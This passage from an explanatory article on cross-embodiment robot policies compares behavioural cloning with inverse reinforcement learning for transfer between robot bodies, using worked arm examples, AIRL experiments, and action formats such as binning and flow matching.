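# Robot policies trained across many bodies, and whether copied behaviour transfers

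## What is a cross-embodiment robot policy, and how is it trained?

A cross-embodiment robot policy is a single neural network that controls several kinds of robot and is trained on recordings from all of them. Most such policies handle manipulation tasks, such as picking things up, opening drawers and folding clothes. Roboticists used to train a separate model for each robot, and often for each task or room. Since about 2023, some of the most prominent systems have pooled data from many robots, and their developers report that recordings of a behaviour on one robot help another perform it better, or even perform it for the first time.

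A robot's embodiment, or body, consists of its joints, gripper, sensors, camera placement, and the controller that turns commands into motion. The controller is included because two arms can receive the same command and move differently. *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (Domae, Shirai and colleagues, 2026), a survey from Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology, gives the example of lifting a cup. The goal stays the same when the hand has a different number of fingers, but the grasp can change.

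A policy is a function that takes an observation, and usually an instruction such as "put away the dishes", and returns the robot's next action. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes a household robot model from Physical Intelligence whose observation combines the images from all the robot's cameras with its joint angles, gripper pose, torso height and base velocity. Roboticists call the non-camera part proprioception, the robot's reading of its own configuration. The action can be as simple as seven numbers. In *GeoAware-VLA* (2025), three of them specify how far the gripper should move along each axis, three how far it should turn, and one whether it should be open or closed. Most current policies output a "chunk", a short run of future actions, and the robot carries out some or all of it before the policy takes a new observation. Many of these policies are vision-language-action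 models (VLAs), which developers make by taking a model already trained on images and text and training it further to output robot actions.

The policies are trained on demonstrations. Typically, a person steers the robot through a task by remote control while a computer records the camera images, joint positions and commands. Someone then adds the instruction in words. In *How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?* (2026), each training example pairs an image, an instruction and a short window of recent robot states with the chunk of actions the expert took next.

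### Learning by copying

Behavioural cloning, or copying for short, turns those recordings into a policy by ordinary supervised learning. The input is what the robot observed and the label is what the demonstrator did. Black and colleagues give an objective that recurs almost unchanged across the field. As an average over the $N$ recorded moments in the demonstrations, it comes to this:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(A_i \mid o_i, \ell_i)$$

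Here $o_i$ is the observation at moment $i$ (camera images plus joint state), $\ell_i$ the instruction, $A_i$ the chunk of actions the demonstrator took from that moment on, and $\theta$ the network's adjustable weights. Given an observation and an instruction, the network $\pi_\theta$ assigns probabilities to the possible chunks. Training adjusts $\theta$ to make the recorded chunk more probable, on average over all the recorded moments. The logarithm penalizes confident errors heavily. The loss is about 0.7 when the network gives the recorded chunk a probability of one half, and about 4.6 when it gives it one in a hundred.

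Black and colleagues point out that when designers split actions into discrete tokens, training the policy becomes next-token prediction, as in language models. Systems that generate continuous motion optimize an approximation to the same objective.

The formula has no term for success, so a fumbled grasp in the recordings counts as much as a clean one. This gives developers a good reason to prefer high-quality human demonstrations. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) also train *π0.7*, a later Physical Intelligence system, on failures, clumsy demonstrations and recordings of robots running by themselves. They label the episodes with how long the robot took, a quality score from one to five, and whether it made a mistake in a given stretch. The objective is still the log-probability of the recorded actions, but now conditional on those labels as well. The system therefore learns from failures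 by copying them, with labels that describe them accurately. The researchers argue that without the labels, the network would average together incompatible ways of doing the task. At run time, the operator asks for speed, high quality and no mistakes.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead uses demonstrations to infer a reward function, which scores states or actions by how well the task is going but doesn't specify how to do it. The learner then uses reinforcement learning to find behaviour that scores well on its own body. The reinforcement learning objective, which *RL²-VLA* (2026) presents alongside the cloning objective, is to maximize the expected value of $\sum_t \gamma^{t-1} r^t$, the sum of the rewards $r$ collected over an episode, with later ones discounted by a factor $\gamma$. The demonstrator's actions do not appear in that sum, which is the basis for the old argument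 that a reward still works on a different body while a copied policy does not.

### Why laboratories pool their data

Language and vision models can train on data from the internet. Domae and colleagues cite the roboticist Ken Goldberg's argument that robotics has no comparable supply of observations paired with action commands. A video of someone washing dishes shows the scene, but it contains no commands that a robot arm could copy. Robot data therefore accumulates only as fast as real machines perform tasks, often with a person controlling them.

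The data any one laboratory gathers this way also tends to be narrow. O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues (2023) observe in *Open X-Embodiment* that even large collections often cover a single environment, a single set of objects or a small range of tasks. A policy trained only on views of one kitchen from one camera has little chance to learn which features of that kitchen matter. They argue for pooling because many narrow datasets together cover more variation than any one of them does. They present this partly as a bet on the future, and concede that the pool might still be too small to produce the kind of generalization that language models show.

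Black and colleagues wanted their π0.5 model to control mobile robots in real homes, and they had about 400 hours of recordings of robots doing this. In the first phase of training, 97.6% of the examples came from other sources. These included captioned web images and questions about pictures as well as data from other robots, so the percentage shows how scarce the directly relevant data was, but not how much data from one robot body helped with another.

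### From one model per robot to a shared pool

Sharing data across robots is older than the present style of training. *RoboNet* (Dasari, Ebert and colleagues, 2019) assembled about 162,000 trajectories, nearly 15 million video frames, from seven kinds of robot. The arms mostly made random motions, which are easy to arrange and need little supervision, so the trajectories were not demonstrations. The main method trained a network to predict how the camera image would change if the robot took a given series of actions, rather than to clone behaviour. To move an object, the robot searched for a series of actions whose predicted video showed the object reaching the target, executed the first action, and planned again.

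Dasari and colleagues then left one arm out of the pool, trained on the rest, and fine-tuned the model (that is, trained it further) on 300 to 400 trajectories from the missing arm. On a Kuka arm, the fine-tuned model succeeded in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for a model trained from scratch on the same 400 trajectories and 30% for one trained on 1,800 Kuka trajectories. On a Franka arm, it also succeeded in 40% of trials, only slightly more than the 35% for a model trained on 8,000 Franka trajectories, but it used a twentieth as much Franka data. On a Baxter robot, pre-training on the whole pool gave a lower success rate (58%) than pre-training only on the Sawyer, the arm that looks most like the Baxter on camera (83%). Dasari and colleagues suspected that their networks were too small to learn from the extra variety, and found signs of underfitting even in much larger ones.

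Gato, a DeepMind system presented in *A Generalist Agent* (2022), introduced the format that later policies adopted. One network with one set of weights played Atari games, captioned images, chatted and stacked blocks with a robot arm. This was possible because its designers converted text, pixels, joint readings and button presses into sequences of tokens, and trained a transformer, the network design behind language models, to predict the text and action tokens. The paper calls Gato "multi-embodiment", which is true of its simulated bodies, but its only real-robot data came from a Sawyer arm.

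Bousmalis, Vezzani and colleagues (2023), in *RoboCat*, applied the Gato design to several real arms. They trained the network on data from simulated and physical Sawyer and Panda arms, and specified each task with a picture of the finished result instead of a sentence. The network produced commands of different lengths, with five numbers for the real Sawyer and seven for the Panda. A harder test used a KUKA arm with a three-fingered hand, which takes 14 numbers and was absent from the original training data. RoboCat succeeded 56% of the time after fine-tuning on 500 demonstrations of lifting a gear, and 86% after 1,000. A variant trained on fewer tasks was also tested on the KUKA without any KUKA data, and its success rate was zero.

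RoboCat's policy learned by cloning alone. The project used rewards only to sort recordings and to tell when the scene needed resetting. These rewards came from classifiers trained to recognize from camera images when a task was complete.

Later in 2023, O'Neill and colleagues in the Open X-Embodiment collaboration converted 60 existing datasets from 34 laboratories into a common format, rather than recording a new one. The combined data contains over a million trajectories from 22 embodiments, including single arms, two-armed robots and quadrupeds. The team then trained two existing network designs on data from nine of the manipulators, without adding any component to handle the differences between bodies. The resulting models are called RT-X.

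### Four kinds of transfer

A claim that a policy "transfers across embodiments" can mean at least four things, and the phrase by itself does not say which.

- (a) A known robot gets better at its own tasks. The robot contributed demonstrations of the task, and adding other robots' data lifts its success rate above what its own data would give.
- (b) A known robot performs a skill recorded only on another. The robot contributed data, but none of it showed this skill.
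- (c) An unseen body works after a few demonstrations. The robot contributed nothing to the original training, and the developers then fine-tune the policy on a small set of its recordings.
- (d) An unseen body works with no demonstrations at all.

In early work, the full RoboCat model did better than its restricted variant on the tasks both had trained on, which looks like (a) on this scale. But the full model also trained on extra tasks and objects, not just extra robot data, so the comparison cannot isolate what the other bodies contributed. A clean test of (a) keeps the network fixed and adds only data from other robots.

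For (b), the restricted RoboCat variant made a simulated Sawyer arm stack a set of objects that the training data had shown only with a simulated Panda. This was a modest step, since the two arms had the same gripper and the network had seen the Sawyer stack other things. Ai and colleagues report a more ambitious case for π0.7, in which a robot that had never trained on any laundry task folded t-shirts as well as expert human operators did on their first attempts with the same machine. They call this "zero-shot cross-embodiment generalization" in their abstract, and a reader could easily take it for (d), but the robot's training lacked the skill. "Zero-shot" means only that some ingredient had no training data, so readers have to check which one.

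RoboCat's results on the KUKA after fine-tuning belong to (c), as do RoboNet's on held-out arms, though RoboNet's few hundred trajectories were random motions. These results have to be compared with a baseline, because a few hundred recordings might be enough without data from other robots. Dasari and colleagues tested this by training from scratch on the same data. Bousmalis and colleagues compared RoboCat with networks pre-trained on ordinary images, which did very poorly on the new tasks even with 1,000 demonstrations.

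As for (d), Dasari and colleagues wrote in 2019 that zero-shot generalization to an entirely new arm "is not possible". RoboCat's score of zero on the KUKA is consistent with this, but the KUKA needed commands of 14 numbers and the network had never produced more than seven. The result is therefore weak evidence about how the network would do on a new arm that takes familiar commands.

The four kinds are listed roughly in order of difficulty, but moving a policy between two nearly identical arms with no new data may well be easier than getting a known robot to fold its first shirt. Even without demonstrations, as in (d), putting a model on a new robot can take further work. Domae and colleagues list aligning its outputs with the controller, calibrating, making contact stable, and arranging for safe stops and recovery. Papers seldom report this work, and two policies with the same zero-shot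 success rate may have needed very different amounts of it.

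## Why expect a reward to survive a change of body when a copied policy would not?

The case for rewards dates from the first papers on inverse reinforcement learning. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), Ng and Russell wanted to recover a reward function from observed behaviour, partly so that a machine could learn a skill from an expert. They preferred recovering the reward to recovering the expert's policy because they considered the reward "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", as quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*.

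A change in the agent or the setting may change which actions are right, but it usually doesn't change what counts as doing the task well. A learner that has the reward can therefore work out new actions for itself.

Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) list the idea among the motivations for IRL and call it a "presupposition", which seems accurate. Ng and Russell derive three algorithms for extracting a reward, two for a learner that knows the expert's whole policy and one for a learner that has seen only some trajectories, and test them on simple problems. Whether an extracted reward then works for a different agent is a separate question. The idea is still current, though. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability* (2025) states that the main strength of reward learning is that a reward is a "succinct and transferable representation" of an agent's preferences.

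Arora and Doshi (2021), in *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning*, give the reasoning in more detail and credit it to Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments*. They call the reward "inherently more transferable" than the observed agent's policy. They argue that even a slight change in the environment, such as a different level of noise in the transition function (the rule that gives the probability of each next state after an action), will probably make a learned policy unusable, because there may be no straightforward way to revise it. The same change leaves the reward as good as before. If a learner meets states the demonstrator never encountered, they expect that the reward could be extended to cover them, but that the policy would have to be discarded if those states were important.

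These examples are about environments, but extending them to bodies is a natural step, because a robot with longer links or weaker motors ends up in a different state after the same command. Changing the body therefore changes the transition function. But Arora and Doshi are fairly cautious about giving a reward to a different agent. They write that the learner can use the reward as it stands if it shares the demonstrator's environment, actions and goals, and that the reward is still a useful basis if the two agents differ "mildly". In their 2018 preprint, they required only a shared environment and shared goals, and they added shared actions in the published version. The addition matters here because a robot with a different arm will often have different actions. Under the published wording, a reward transferred to such a robot is a starting point that may need work.

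### The argument on a two-joint arm

A two-joint arm lying flat on a table is enough to show how the argument works and where it needs care. Put the shoulder at the origin, let $\theta_1$ be the angle between the first link and the x-axis, and let $\theta_2$ be the bend at the elbow. With links of length $l_1$ and $l_2$, the hand is at

$$x = l_1\cos\theta_1 + l_2\cos(\theta_1+\theta_2), \qquad y = l_1\sin\theta_1 + l_2\sin(\theta_1+\theta_2).$$

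A demonstrator uses an arm with two 0.3 m links to reach a block at (0.4, 0.2) m, about 0.447 m from the shoulder. The arm ends with its shoulder at about −15.2 degrees and its elbow at 83.6 degrees.

Suppose a policy copies those angles exactly onto an arm with links of 0.4 m and 0.2 m. The total length is the same, but the hand ends up at about (0.46, 0.08), roughly 13 cm from the block.

Copying the position of the hand works better. The command is now to put the hand at (0.4, 0.2), and the new arm's controller solves the two equations for its own joint angles, which are 0 and 90 degrees. This is still behavioural cloning, but the label is a different recorded quantity. The controller can solve the equations only because whoever wrote it supplied the new arm's link lengths.

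Neither kind of copy works on an arm with two 0.2 m links, because even at full stretch it reaches only 0.4 m and the hand stops almost 5 cm short. But suppose the point of reaching was to push the block. A reward for moving the block depends on where the block goes, not on where the hand is. Poking the block with a ten-centimetre stick, which no demonstration showed, therefore scores as well as pushing it by hand, and both score higher than stretching towards it and stopping.

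| What the new arm receives | Links of 0.4 m and 0.2 m | Links of 0.2 m and 0.2 m |
|---|---|---|
| The demonstrated joint angles | Misses by 13 cm | Misses by 15 cm |
| The demonstrated hand position | Reaches the block | Stops almost 5 cm short |
| A reward for moving the block | Favours pushing it by hand | Favours a tool, if the learner finds one |

The reward doesn't help the learner find the stick, though. If the score stays at zero until the block moves, an arm that tries motions at random may never pick the stick up, even if the reward is correct for that arm. A policy that transfers lets the new robot do the task, while a reward that transfers only ensures that the best-scoring behaviour on the new robot is the right one. The robot still has to find that behaviour through practice or in simulation.

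The example also assumes that the learner has the right reward. The demonstration on the first arm is equally optimal whether the reward is for moving the block, putting the hand at (0.4, 0.2), or holding the joints at −15.2 and 83.6 degrees. The joint-angle reward would transfer to a new arm just as badly as the copied angles did. Ng and Russell use the term "degeneracy" for this ambiguity in the reward and treat it as a key issue for all their algorithms. Arora and Doshi note that even a reward of zero everywhere fits any demonstration, since every policy is then optimal. Ng and Russell suggest choosing the reward that most sharply separates the observed policy from worse ones. That rules out the reward of zero, but in the arm example it gives no obvious reason to prefer the block reward to the joint-angle reward.

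### An ant with two disabled legs

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, put the argument to an experimental test that included a change of body. They begin with a form of degeneracy that does no harm until the dynamics change. Take any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number to each state, and add to the true reward $r$ a bonus for moving to states where $\Phi$ is higher:

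$$\hat r(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $s$ is the current state, $a$ the action, $s'$ the next state and $\gamma$ the discount factor. Over a long run the bonuses cancel, apart from a term that depends only on the starting state, so the same policy is optimal under $r$ and $\hat r$. Demonstrations from an optimal expert therefore don't show which of the two rewards the expert is maximising. Roboticists call these bonuses shaping.

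A learned reward can fail on a new body if it depends on actions. If turning the shoulder left brought the old arm's hand nearer the block, the learner might assign that turn two points. On a new arm the same turn may move the hand somewhere else, but it still earns two points. Fu and colleagues therefore restrict the learned reward to a function of the state alone. They prove that such a reward gives the correct optimal policy under any dynamics, provided that the true reward also depends only on the state and the original dynamics meet a technical condition.

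Their method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), trains a policy and a classifier in alternation. The policy acts, the classifier learns to tell its behaviour from the expert's, and the policy then trains on a reward computed from the classifier's output. AIRL builds the classifier around a score with two parts:

$$f(s,s') = g(s) + \gamma\,h(s') - h(s)$$

The learner keeps the function $g$ as the reward. The function $h$ is meant to account for the shaping, and the learner can discard it when the setting changes.

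The main comparison is with generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which also trains a policy against a classifier but aims only to recover the expert's policy. When GAIL fully succeeds, its classifier scores every state and action 0.5, so it contains no reward to reuse. Fu and colleagues also tested GAN-GCL, an earlier adversarial IRL method that judges whole trajectories rather than single steps. All the experiments ran in simulation. The experts were policies trained by reinforcement learning on the true reward, which the researchers hid from the IRL methods.

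One of the two transfer tasks was a small maze in which a point had to get around a wall to a goal. In training the way round was on the left, and at test time it was on the right. For the other task, the researchers trained a four-legged "ant" to run forwards, then shrank and disabled its two front legs. They retrained a new policy on each learned reward in the changed setting, but ran the GAIL policy as it was. As a ceiling, they also trained a policy on the true reward. Fu and colleagues report these mean scores over five runs, where higher is better:

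| What was carried over | Maze with the opening moved | Ant with two legs disabled |
|---|---|---|
| GAIL policy, no retraining | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| GAN-GCL reward on states and actions | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| GAN-GCL reward on states only | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| AIRL reward on states and actions | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| AIRL reward on states only | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| True reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |

With the state-only AIRL reward, the point in the maze did almost as well as with the true reward. The altered ant learned to turn to face forwards and crawl on its hind legs, whereas the original ant ran sideways. The copied policy had been close to optimal on the intact ant but didn't move the altered one forwards at all. With the learned reward, the altered ant scored about halfway between the copied policy and an ant trained on the true reward, so the learned reward was good enough to produce a new gait but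 well short of ideal.

Three of the four learned rewards in the table failed on both tasks, and in the maze all three did slightly or considerably worse than the copied policy. Fu and colleagues explain that the state-action rewards encouraged the point to take its old path, which the wall now blocked. Those rewards had in effect copied the behaviour. A smaller test on random problems with 16 states and four actions gave the same result. After the researchers changed the transition probabilities, the state-only AIRL reward still led to optimal behaviour, while the state-action version did only marginally better than a random policy.

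Restricting the reward to states lowers performance when the robot and its surroundings stay the same. On Half-Cheetah, a standard simulated running task, AIRL scored 1,839.8 with an unrestricted reward and 891.9 with a state-only one. GAIL scored 1,642.8 on the same task, and Fu and colleagues found the difference between GAIL and unrestricted AIRL negligible across their benchmarks. These results give little reason to prefer a reward to a copied policy when neither the robot nor its surroundings will change.

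The ant experiment shows that a reward can produce behaviour on a changed body that no demonstration contained, but it is limited evidence about cross-embodiment policies. Only the learner with the reward could practise on the altered ant before the test. Allowing such practice is part of the point of a reward, since a policy alone gives a robot nothing to practise towards, but the scores therefore compare a reward plus practice with a copy that had no practice. The GAIL policy had also trained on a single body, so it lacked the opportunity that policies trained on many robots have, to some extent, to learn how a gait should vary with the legs available. Finally, Fu and colleagues picked changes that made the old behaviour wrong, with a blocked path in one task and missing legs in the other. No copy of that behaviour could have succeeded, so the experiment gives little evidence about bodies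 on which the demonstrated behaviour would still be right.

Learned rewards can also fail under changes much smaller than a new body, such as a new start position. A later paper, *BC-IRL: Learning Generalizable Reward Functions from Demonstrations* (2023), tested whether learned rewards could train policies for start and goal positions that the demonstrations hadn't covered. It found that earlier IRL methods overfitted to the demonstrations and failed to learn rewards that generalize.

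### What exactly does the argument claim?

The argument is usually summarized as the claim that a reward survives a change of body but a copied policy doesn't. This can mean three things, and different evidence would count against each.

Taken literally, the claim means that only rewards transfer, and a copied policy fails on every body except those it learned from. A single policy trained purely by cloning would refute this if it did a task on a robot that contributed no data, and succeeded more often than chance or a trivial controller could. The two-joint arm is already a counterexample in theory, since the copied hand position brings the arm with links of 0.4 m and 0.2 m to the block.

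The researchers quoted here claim that rewards transfer better than policies, not that copied policies fail to transfer. Arora and Doshi write "more transferable", and Ng and Russell write "most", which ranks the policy lower without ruling it out. Fu and colleagues call a policy "a less portable representation for transfer". *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization* (2016) makes a similar comparison, saying that IRL can generalize to unfamiliar states "much more effectively" than a method that learns a policy directly. Arora and Doshi come closest to the stronger claim when they remark that slight changes will probably make a policy unusable. That prediction is wrong if copied policies often still work after slight changes, even if rewards do better overall.

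Successes by copied policies can't by themselves refute the claim that rewards transfer better, because a reward might have done better still on the same robot. Refuting it would require tests in which copied policies regularly matched or beat rewards, given the same demonstrations and the same new body. Such tests are hard to make fair. With a reward, the new robot has to practise, which takes time and wears it down, while a copied policy may need a few dozen new demonstrations, which take human labour. There is no agreed way to weigh these against each other.

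Cloning also has a weakness unrelated to bodies. A cloned policy makes small errors, which take it into situations the demonstrator never met, where it makes larger ones. *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization* argues that IRL avoids these cascading errors by fitting whole trajectories rather than single actions. A reward could therefore beat a cloned policy on a new robot for the same reason it would have on the original one. A fair test has to measure both methods on the original robot too, and compare how much performance each loses on the new one.

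The arm and the ant also suggest a narrower claim, that a copied policy transfers only while the right behaviour is the same on both bodies. On this view, a copied hand position was an easy case for the arm with links of 0.4 m and 0.2 m, and a hopeless one for the arm with two links of 0.2 m. Failures on bodies that call for the same behaviour wouldn't count against this claim, since a policy can fail for other reasons, such as a camera in an unfamiliar place. A policy trained by cloning alone would count against it if it acted in a way that suited the new body and that no demonstration contained. An example would be the shortest arm picking up a stick to reach the block when nobody had ever shown any robot using a tool. Such a result is most likely to come from policies that adapt to the body they control.

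This is a real test only if "the same behaviour" is defined in advance. The first two arms need different joint angles but the same hand position, so whether they share a behaviour depends on whether the policy outputs joint angles or hand positions. Without a fixed definition, a defender of the claim could explain away any success by describing the behaviour more vaguely. For example, if the behaviour is "move the block", even the arm with the stick did what the demonstrator did.

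## How can one policy control robots with different bodies?

A neural network normally has an output of fixed size, but robots differ in the number and position of their joints. Anyone who trains one policy for several robots therefore has to decide what the output numbers represent and how to turn them into motion on each robot. In the two-joint example, whether the copy reached the block depended on this choice. The more the code between the policy and the motors handles differences between bodies, the less the policy has to learn about them, and its success then shows less about what copying can transfer.

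### One action, from the network to the motor

The RT-X models use one of the simplest formats. For each dataset, O'Neill and colleagues picked one camera view, resized the images to a common resolution, and converted the recorded commands into seven numbers for the gripper's position (x, y and z), rotation (roll, pitch and yaw) and opening. In some datasets the numbers are rates of change instead. The team then normalized each dataset's numbers separately and divided each number's range into 256 equal bins. The network produces an action by picking one bin for each of the seven numbers, plus one for an eighth number that can end the episode. RT-1-X, a network of 35 million parameters designed for robots, picks the bins directly. RT-2-X, which builds on a vision-language model, writes them as text, in strings such as "1 128 91 241 5 101 127".

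Take the x number alone, and suppose the network picks bin 191, counting from 0. If the normalized range runs from −1 to 1, the middle of that bin is 0.496. Software now has to undo the normalization. A common rule for normalizing a recorded command $a$ is

$$\tilde a = 2\,\frac{a - a_{\text{low}}}{a_{\text{high}} - a_{\text{low}}} - 1$$

where $a_{\text{low}}$ and $a_{\text{high}}$ are limits that contain nearly all such commands in the dataset. If one robot's recordings contain steps between −5 and 5 cm, running the rule backwards turns 0.496 into about 2.5 cm. If another robot's steps lie between −2 and 2 cm, the same output becomes about 1 cm.

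The robot's controller then converts the hand motion into joint angles, without using the network. Suppose two of the two-joint arms have their hands at (0.4, 0.2) m, and both receive a command to move 2.5 cm along x. The arm with two 0.3 m links turns its shoulder by 2.0 degrees and straightens its elbow by 6.7 degrees. The arm with links of 0.4 m and 0.2 m turns its shoulder by 0.2 degrees and straightens its elbow by 7.4 degrees. Finally, a feedback loop at each joint adjusts the motor until the measured angle matches the target. These loops typically run far faster than the policy, which in RT-X outputs an action 3 to 10 times a second.

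The seven shared numbers can mean different things on different robots. O'Neill and colleagues did not align the coordinate frames across datasets, so x might point away from the base on one robot and sideways on another. They also kept each robot's original control scheme, so 0.496 can stand for a target position, a distance to move or a speed. They acknowledge that the same action vector can produce very different motions on different robots. The network receives only images and an instruction, so it has to infer from them which robot it is controlling and which convention applies. This can work for a robot in the training data, but for a new robot the network has learned no convention, and there are no dataset statistics for undoing the normalization.

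Later projects made the conventions more uniform. *Octo* (Ghosh, Walke and colleagues, 2024) kept only datasets whose commands specify a change in the gripper's pose, made 1 mean an open gripper and 0 a closed one in every dataset, and filled in zeros for missing cameras. *LAP* (Zha, Hancock and colleagues, 2026) went further by using axes on which x is forward, y is left and z is up, and by taking the normalization limits from the 1st and 99th percentiles of all the training data together. A 2.5 cm step then has the same normalized value on every robot, including robots absent from training, because *LAP* reuses the same limits for them. The drawback is that a robot that makes only small motions uses only a small part of the normalized range.

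### Padded vectors and robot-specific layers

Seven numbers are too few for a robot with two arms. They also don't specify where a seven-joint arm should put its elbow, which can usually be in many places while the hand stays in one pose. π0, the predecessor of π0.5, uses a vector of 18 numbers, enough for two six-joint arms, two grippers, a mobile base and a torso that moves up and down (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024). Robots that need fewer numbers use part of the vector, and zeros fill the rest. A UR5e arm needs seven numbers, a Franka arm eight, a fixed pair of arms 14, and a pair of arms on wheels 16 or 17.

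Padding makes the vectors equally long, but the same entry can still mean different things on different robots. If the designers add zeros at the end, the seventh number drives the gripper on a UR5e and the last joint on a Franka. Even the third joint may turn about a different axis on one arm than on another. A network that outputs joint commands therefore has to learn how each arm's joints move its hand, whereas RT-X leaves that calculation to the controller. The joint readings in π0's input help because, together with the images, they indicate which robot is running and how it is posed.

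Another option is to give each robot some layers of its own. *GR00T N1* (2025) describes a model for humanoids and other robots in which a small network for each embodiment converts that robot's joint readings and actions into vectors of the same size. A shared transformer then processes these vectors. The separate networks can handle differences in the number, order and units of the joints, but each new robot needs its own trained network. *X-DiffVLA* (2026) identifies the same limitation in action heads, the final layers that turn a network's internal representation into commands, since a new robot shape typically needs a newly fine-tuned head.

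Octo has one shared output head during its first phase of training, and users can attach a different one when they fine-tune it. Ghosh and colleagues tried this on two tasks that required joint positions instead of end-effector commands, with about 100 demonstrations for each. Octo succeeded in 60% of trials at picking up objects, compared with 0% for a network trained from scratch, and in 80% of trials on a two-armed robot, compared with 20%. The rest of the network was apparently still useful with a new output format. But the network trained from scratch had a different architecture, because Octo's overfitted when trained from scratch on so little data. Some of the gap may therefore come from the architecture rather than from the other robots' recordings.

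According to Zha and colleagues, X-VLA conditions one policy on a "soft prompt" for each embodiment. A soft prompt is a short list of vectors, learned during training, that the network receives along with its ordinary input. It can carry information that the images don't show, such as whether a number means a distance or a speed. But like a separate head, a soft prompt exists only for robots in the training data. Zha and colleagues count X-VLA among the methods that typically need further assumptions or adaptation before they work on an unseen robot.

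### Continuous actions by flow matching

Bins are awkward for fast, dexterous work. Physical Intelligence's blog post announcing *π0* (2024) points out that vision-language models output discrete tokens, while dexterous manipulation can need up to 50 commands a second. At that rate, one second of motion for a pair of arms takes 50 commands of 14 numbers each, or 700 numbers. A model that outputs one token per number has to take 700 steps in sequence, although engineers have developed ways to compress the sequence.

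The simplest alternative is to have the network output ordinary decimal numbers and train it to minimize the squared error. This works badly when demonstrators do the same task in different ways. If half of them reached around a cup to the left and half to the right, the prediction with the least squared error is the average path, which goes straight into the cup.

Flow matching produces continuous numbers without averaging the alternatives together. During training, software takes a demonstrated chunk of actions $A$, draws random noise $\epsilon$ of the same shape, and blends the two in a proportion $\tau$ between 0 and 1:

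$$A^\tau = \tau A + (1-\tau)\,\epsilon$$

The network $v_\theta$ receives the blend, the value of $\tau$ and the observation $o$, and learns to predict the direction from the noise to the demonstrated chunk:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\,v_\theta(A^\tau, \tau, o) - (A - \epsilon)\,\big\|^2$$

(Black and colleagues print the target in the π0 paper with the opposite sign, which doesn't fit their own rule for generating actions.) At run time there is no demonstrated chunk. The policy starts from pure noise and repeatedly takes a small step in the predicted direction:

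$$A^{\tau+\delta} = A^\tau + \delta\, v_\theta(A^\tau, \tau, o)$$

π0 takes ten steps of $\delta = 0.1$ to produce a chunk of 50 actions.

A one-number version shows why this doesn't end in the average. Let −1 mean left and 1 mean right, and suppose the demonstrations are split evenly. Training on squared error alone would give 0. For a perfectly trained flow, the direction at a value $x$ works out as

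$$v(x,\tau) = \frac{\tanh\!\big(\tau x/(1-\tau)^2\big) - x}{1-\tau}$$

When a ten-step run starts from a noise value of 0.5, the value first drifts towards the middle, reaching 0.35 after four steps, then turns back and finishes at 1. A run that starts at −0.5 finishes at −1. Early on, the blend is mostly noise, so it is hard to tell which demonstration it came from, and the best prediction points towards the middle. Later, a positive value is far more likely to have come from a demonstration that went right. The random starting point therefore determines which way the robot goes, and each run ends on an action a demonstrator took.

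Ghosh and colleagues compared the options using a small version of Octo on a single arm, the WidowX. With diffusion, a close relative of flow matching that also removes noise in steps, it succeeded in 83% of 40 trials, compared with 35% for the same network trained on squared error and 18% with bins. But in another of their comparisons, RT-2-X, which uses bins, did about as well as the full-sized Octo, though it has 55 billion parameters to Octo's 93 million.

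The repeated steps take time, so *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (2026) proposes starting from the robot's most recent actions instead of noise. Octo and π0 limit the delay by processing the images and instruction once per chunk and repeating only the part of the network that handles actions. In π0 this part, called the "action expert", has 300 million parameters, while the vision-language model has 3 billion.

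Flow matching improves the precision and speed of a policy's output, but it doesn't make the same numbers represent the same thing on different robots. Designers still have to choose an output format that suits several bodies.

### Latent actions and actions in words

Video has no motor commands to copy, so latent-action methods try to learn a substitute from what changes in the scene. *WLA³* (Liu, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) uses an encoder that receives two nearby moments of a recording, including the robot's joint readings if there are any, and compresses the change between them into 32 numbers with no predefined meanings. A decoder receives the first moment and the 32 numbers, and has to reconstruct the second moment. Having so few numbers pushes the encoder to summarize the change and leave out the rest of the scene.

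Earlier systems such as LAPA and UniVLA also trained robot policies on latent actions. Liu and colleagues argue that such methods typically use a single camera, from which physically different movements can look alike. So they combine several views with the joint readings, and randomly leave out some of these inputs during training so that the encoder doesn't rely on any one of them.

A latent action can't drive a motor, so the WLA³ policy predicts both latent actions, which have the same format for people and all robots, and the robot's own commands, which come from a separate branch. Human video can improve the latent-action predictions, but the policy can learn how to carry them out only from robot recordings. Liu and colleagues report an average success rate of 81.9% on six real-robot tasks, compared with 66.2% for π0.5. WLA³ also has other additions, including a component trained to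 predict future images in compressed form, so the gap can't be attributed to the latent actions alone.

LAP uses ordinary words as the shared format. Software writes each description by adding up the gripper's motion over a chunk and putting it into a template with a verb, direction, magnitude and unit. A chunk that moves the gripper 5.2 cm forward becomes "move forward 5 cm". The verb "tilt" covers roll and pitch, and "rotate" covers yaw. Half of the descriptions give the motion relative to the robot's base and half relative to the gripper, and the prompt specifies which frame is used.

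Zha and colleagues reason that a vision-language model has already learned from images and text what such phrases mean. Training it to output arbitrary action tokens instead could damage the knowledge that would help it on a new robot.

The robot executes motions from an action expert attached to the vision-language model, not the sentences themselves, because generating them word by word would be too slow. The expert produces end-effector motions by flow matching and runs at 25 Hz. During training, its errors don't change the vision-language model, which learns from the words alone, and the expert uses the resulting representations. LAP leaves the same work to the controller as RT-X does, since neither policy outputs joint angles. The words are meant to improve the step from camera images to a direction and distance for the hand.

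### Giving the policy a description of the body

With padded vectors or a shared end-effector format, the network has to infer the body from images and joint readings. A soft prompt or a separate head identifies the robot but doesn't give its dimensions. *OmniAct* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) supplies the geometry directly, as a graph whose nodes are the robot's joints, its fingertips and the point where the gripper holds objects. For every camera, the graph gives each node's position in three dimensions and, for a joint, the axis it turns about or slides along. It also includes each joint's type and current position, and how the nodes are connected.

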